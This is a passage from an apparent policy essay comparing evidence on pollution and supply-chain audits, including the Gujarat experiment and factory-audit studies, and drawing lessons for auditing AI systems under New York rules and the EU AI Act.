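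The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the effect, and limiting the weight of the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but call these figures tentative. They also warn that over time the people repeating the readings might collude with the auditors.

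The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and an auditor who needed the plant's business next year would still have a reason to be lenient. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that accuracy pay had an effect.

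More inspections alone did much less than the audit reforms. In a parallel experiment, the same team had the Board double its inspections of some plants, and those plants complied only slightly more often. Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of audit reforms in another industry.

### Who pays the factory auditor

Clothing and electronics brands also hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories meet rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory under different conditions, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or location, don't affect the results.

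When the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, auditors reported 8% fewer violations, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer. Each additional training course that a team's most trained member had taken was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations. Teams with at least one woman reported 6–7% more violations than all-male teams. Unannounced visits, which the EU made compulsory for medical devices after the PIP scandal, found slightly more violations, but the difference could be due to chance.

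The 8% difference is much smaller than the 80% fall in false passes in Gujarat, but the two figures measure different things. Short and colleagues had no repeat readings, so they know how many violations auditors reported but not how many there were. The brands usually decided who paid, and they may have made factories pay at times when conditions were better. The same large auditing company also wrote the report whoever paid, and it had a reputation to protect with the brands, whereas Gujarat's auditors mostly had to please the plant.

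Factories also had about one fewer violation at their second audit than at their first, and nearly three fewer by the fourth. Supporters of audits could read this as steady improvement, while Michael Power would probably suspect that the factories were learning what auditors look for, and the data don't rule that out. The interviews in *Ethical Audits and the Supply Chains of Global Corporations* describe deception as widespread and known to the brands, and Nike, which has long experience of such audits, concluded in 2012 that "monitoring does not bring about sustainable change". Neither interviews nor counts of reported violations can show how common the deception is.

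### Where checking changed the result

| Programme | Limit on the harm | Who checked | Effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14001, in Potoski and Prakash | In the law, not the standard | An auditor the company hired | Better compliance and lower emissions, though better firms may have joined |
| Responsible Care before 2005, in King and Lenox | None in the programme | The company | None, or slightly worse |
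| Responsible Care from 2005, in Vidovic and colleagues | None in the programme | An outside certifier | None detected |
| State planning laws | None in the planning rule | The state | Lower releases for some years |
| Gujarat's new rules, in Duflo and colleagues | In the law | An assigned auditor, with repeat readings | Lower pollution at the dirtiest plants |

The programmes that did some good were backed by law, even ISO 14001, whose American adopters already had to obey the Clean Air Act. Outside certification had no measurable effect on Responsible Care, whose codes set no limits, so a certifier could confirm only that a company was following them. Laws that required companies to plan did some good without setting limits, though their effect seems to have been temporary.

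A comparison of five programmes can't prove much, because they differ in many other ways. But it suggests that whether a bad finding has consequences for the company may matter more than whether the company assesses itself or an outsider does, which is the question that takes up much of the debate on the AI Act.

### What carries over to AI

AI audits have almost the same conflict of interest. Employers in New York choose and pay their bias auditors, large AI developers in Illinois will do the same from 2028, and X was able to hire a different firm after a critical audit. In a few cases under the AI Act, the Commission, not the provider, selects the notified body, which resembles the first of the four Gujarat changes. But the provider still pays, and the Act doesn't require anyone to repeat a random share of the tests or to reward accuracy.

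Repeating an auditor's measurement should be easier for software than for a chimney. A city could take one in five published bias audits, obtain the same applicants' records and recalculate the impact ratios. It would need to know which version of the tool the auditor tested, which a good log would record. Recalculating would expose an auditor who invented figures or left out applicants to improve the results. It wouldn't have caught the auditors in New York who used random scores, because the city's rules allowed that.

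The effect on pollution is harder to reproduce in AI, because it depended on what the Board did to plants with bad readings. In the earlier example, closing the CV tool's gap cost the provider a net €200,000, and a €2 million fine with a one-in-twenty chance of detection wasn't enough to make that worthwhile. If honest audits raised the chance to one in five, the expected fine would be €400,000 and the provider would close the gap. But this assumes the law penalises a six-point gap. If the law only requires the provider to stay within its own ten-point limit, an honest auditor would find that it did, and the expected fine would be zero.

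A provider whose gap exceeded its limit could also raise the limit, which the plants in Gujarat could not do. If providers choose their own limits, honest auditing might therefore produce accurate files and looser limits, which is close to what critics of neutral standards expect. Discrimination law would still restrain providers to some extent.

Gujarat's limit on particulates was a value choice, as a standard for fairness would be. A stricter limit would have protected more people's lungs but closed more factories, and officials had to decide how strict to make it. Pollution has an agreed limit partly because somebody with authority set one. However, a plant can meet its limits on several pollutants at once, whereas by Chouldechova's equation a CV tool usually can't equalise every measure of fairness when the groups' base rates differ. A legislator who wanted Gujarat's results for hiring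 would therefore have to choose a measure of fairness as well as a number.

Somebody could repeat the tests in a safety framework for the most powerful models, but the results would vary by chance. If the model in the earlier example succeeds half the time, and two honest teams each run ten attempts, their counts will differ by two or more about half the time. The Gujarat researchers faced the same problem because pollution varies from day to day, so they averaged each auditor's errors over nine pollutants before deciding on pay. An AI authority could likewise average over many tests, though this would take more computing time. It would still be checking a score against a limit the developer set, whereas the Gujarat researchers could measure the pollution itself.
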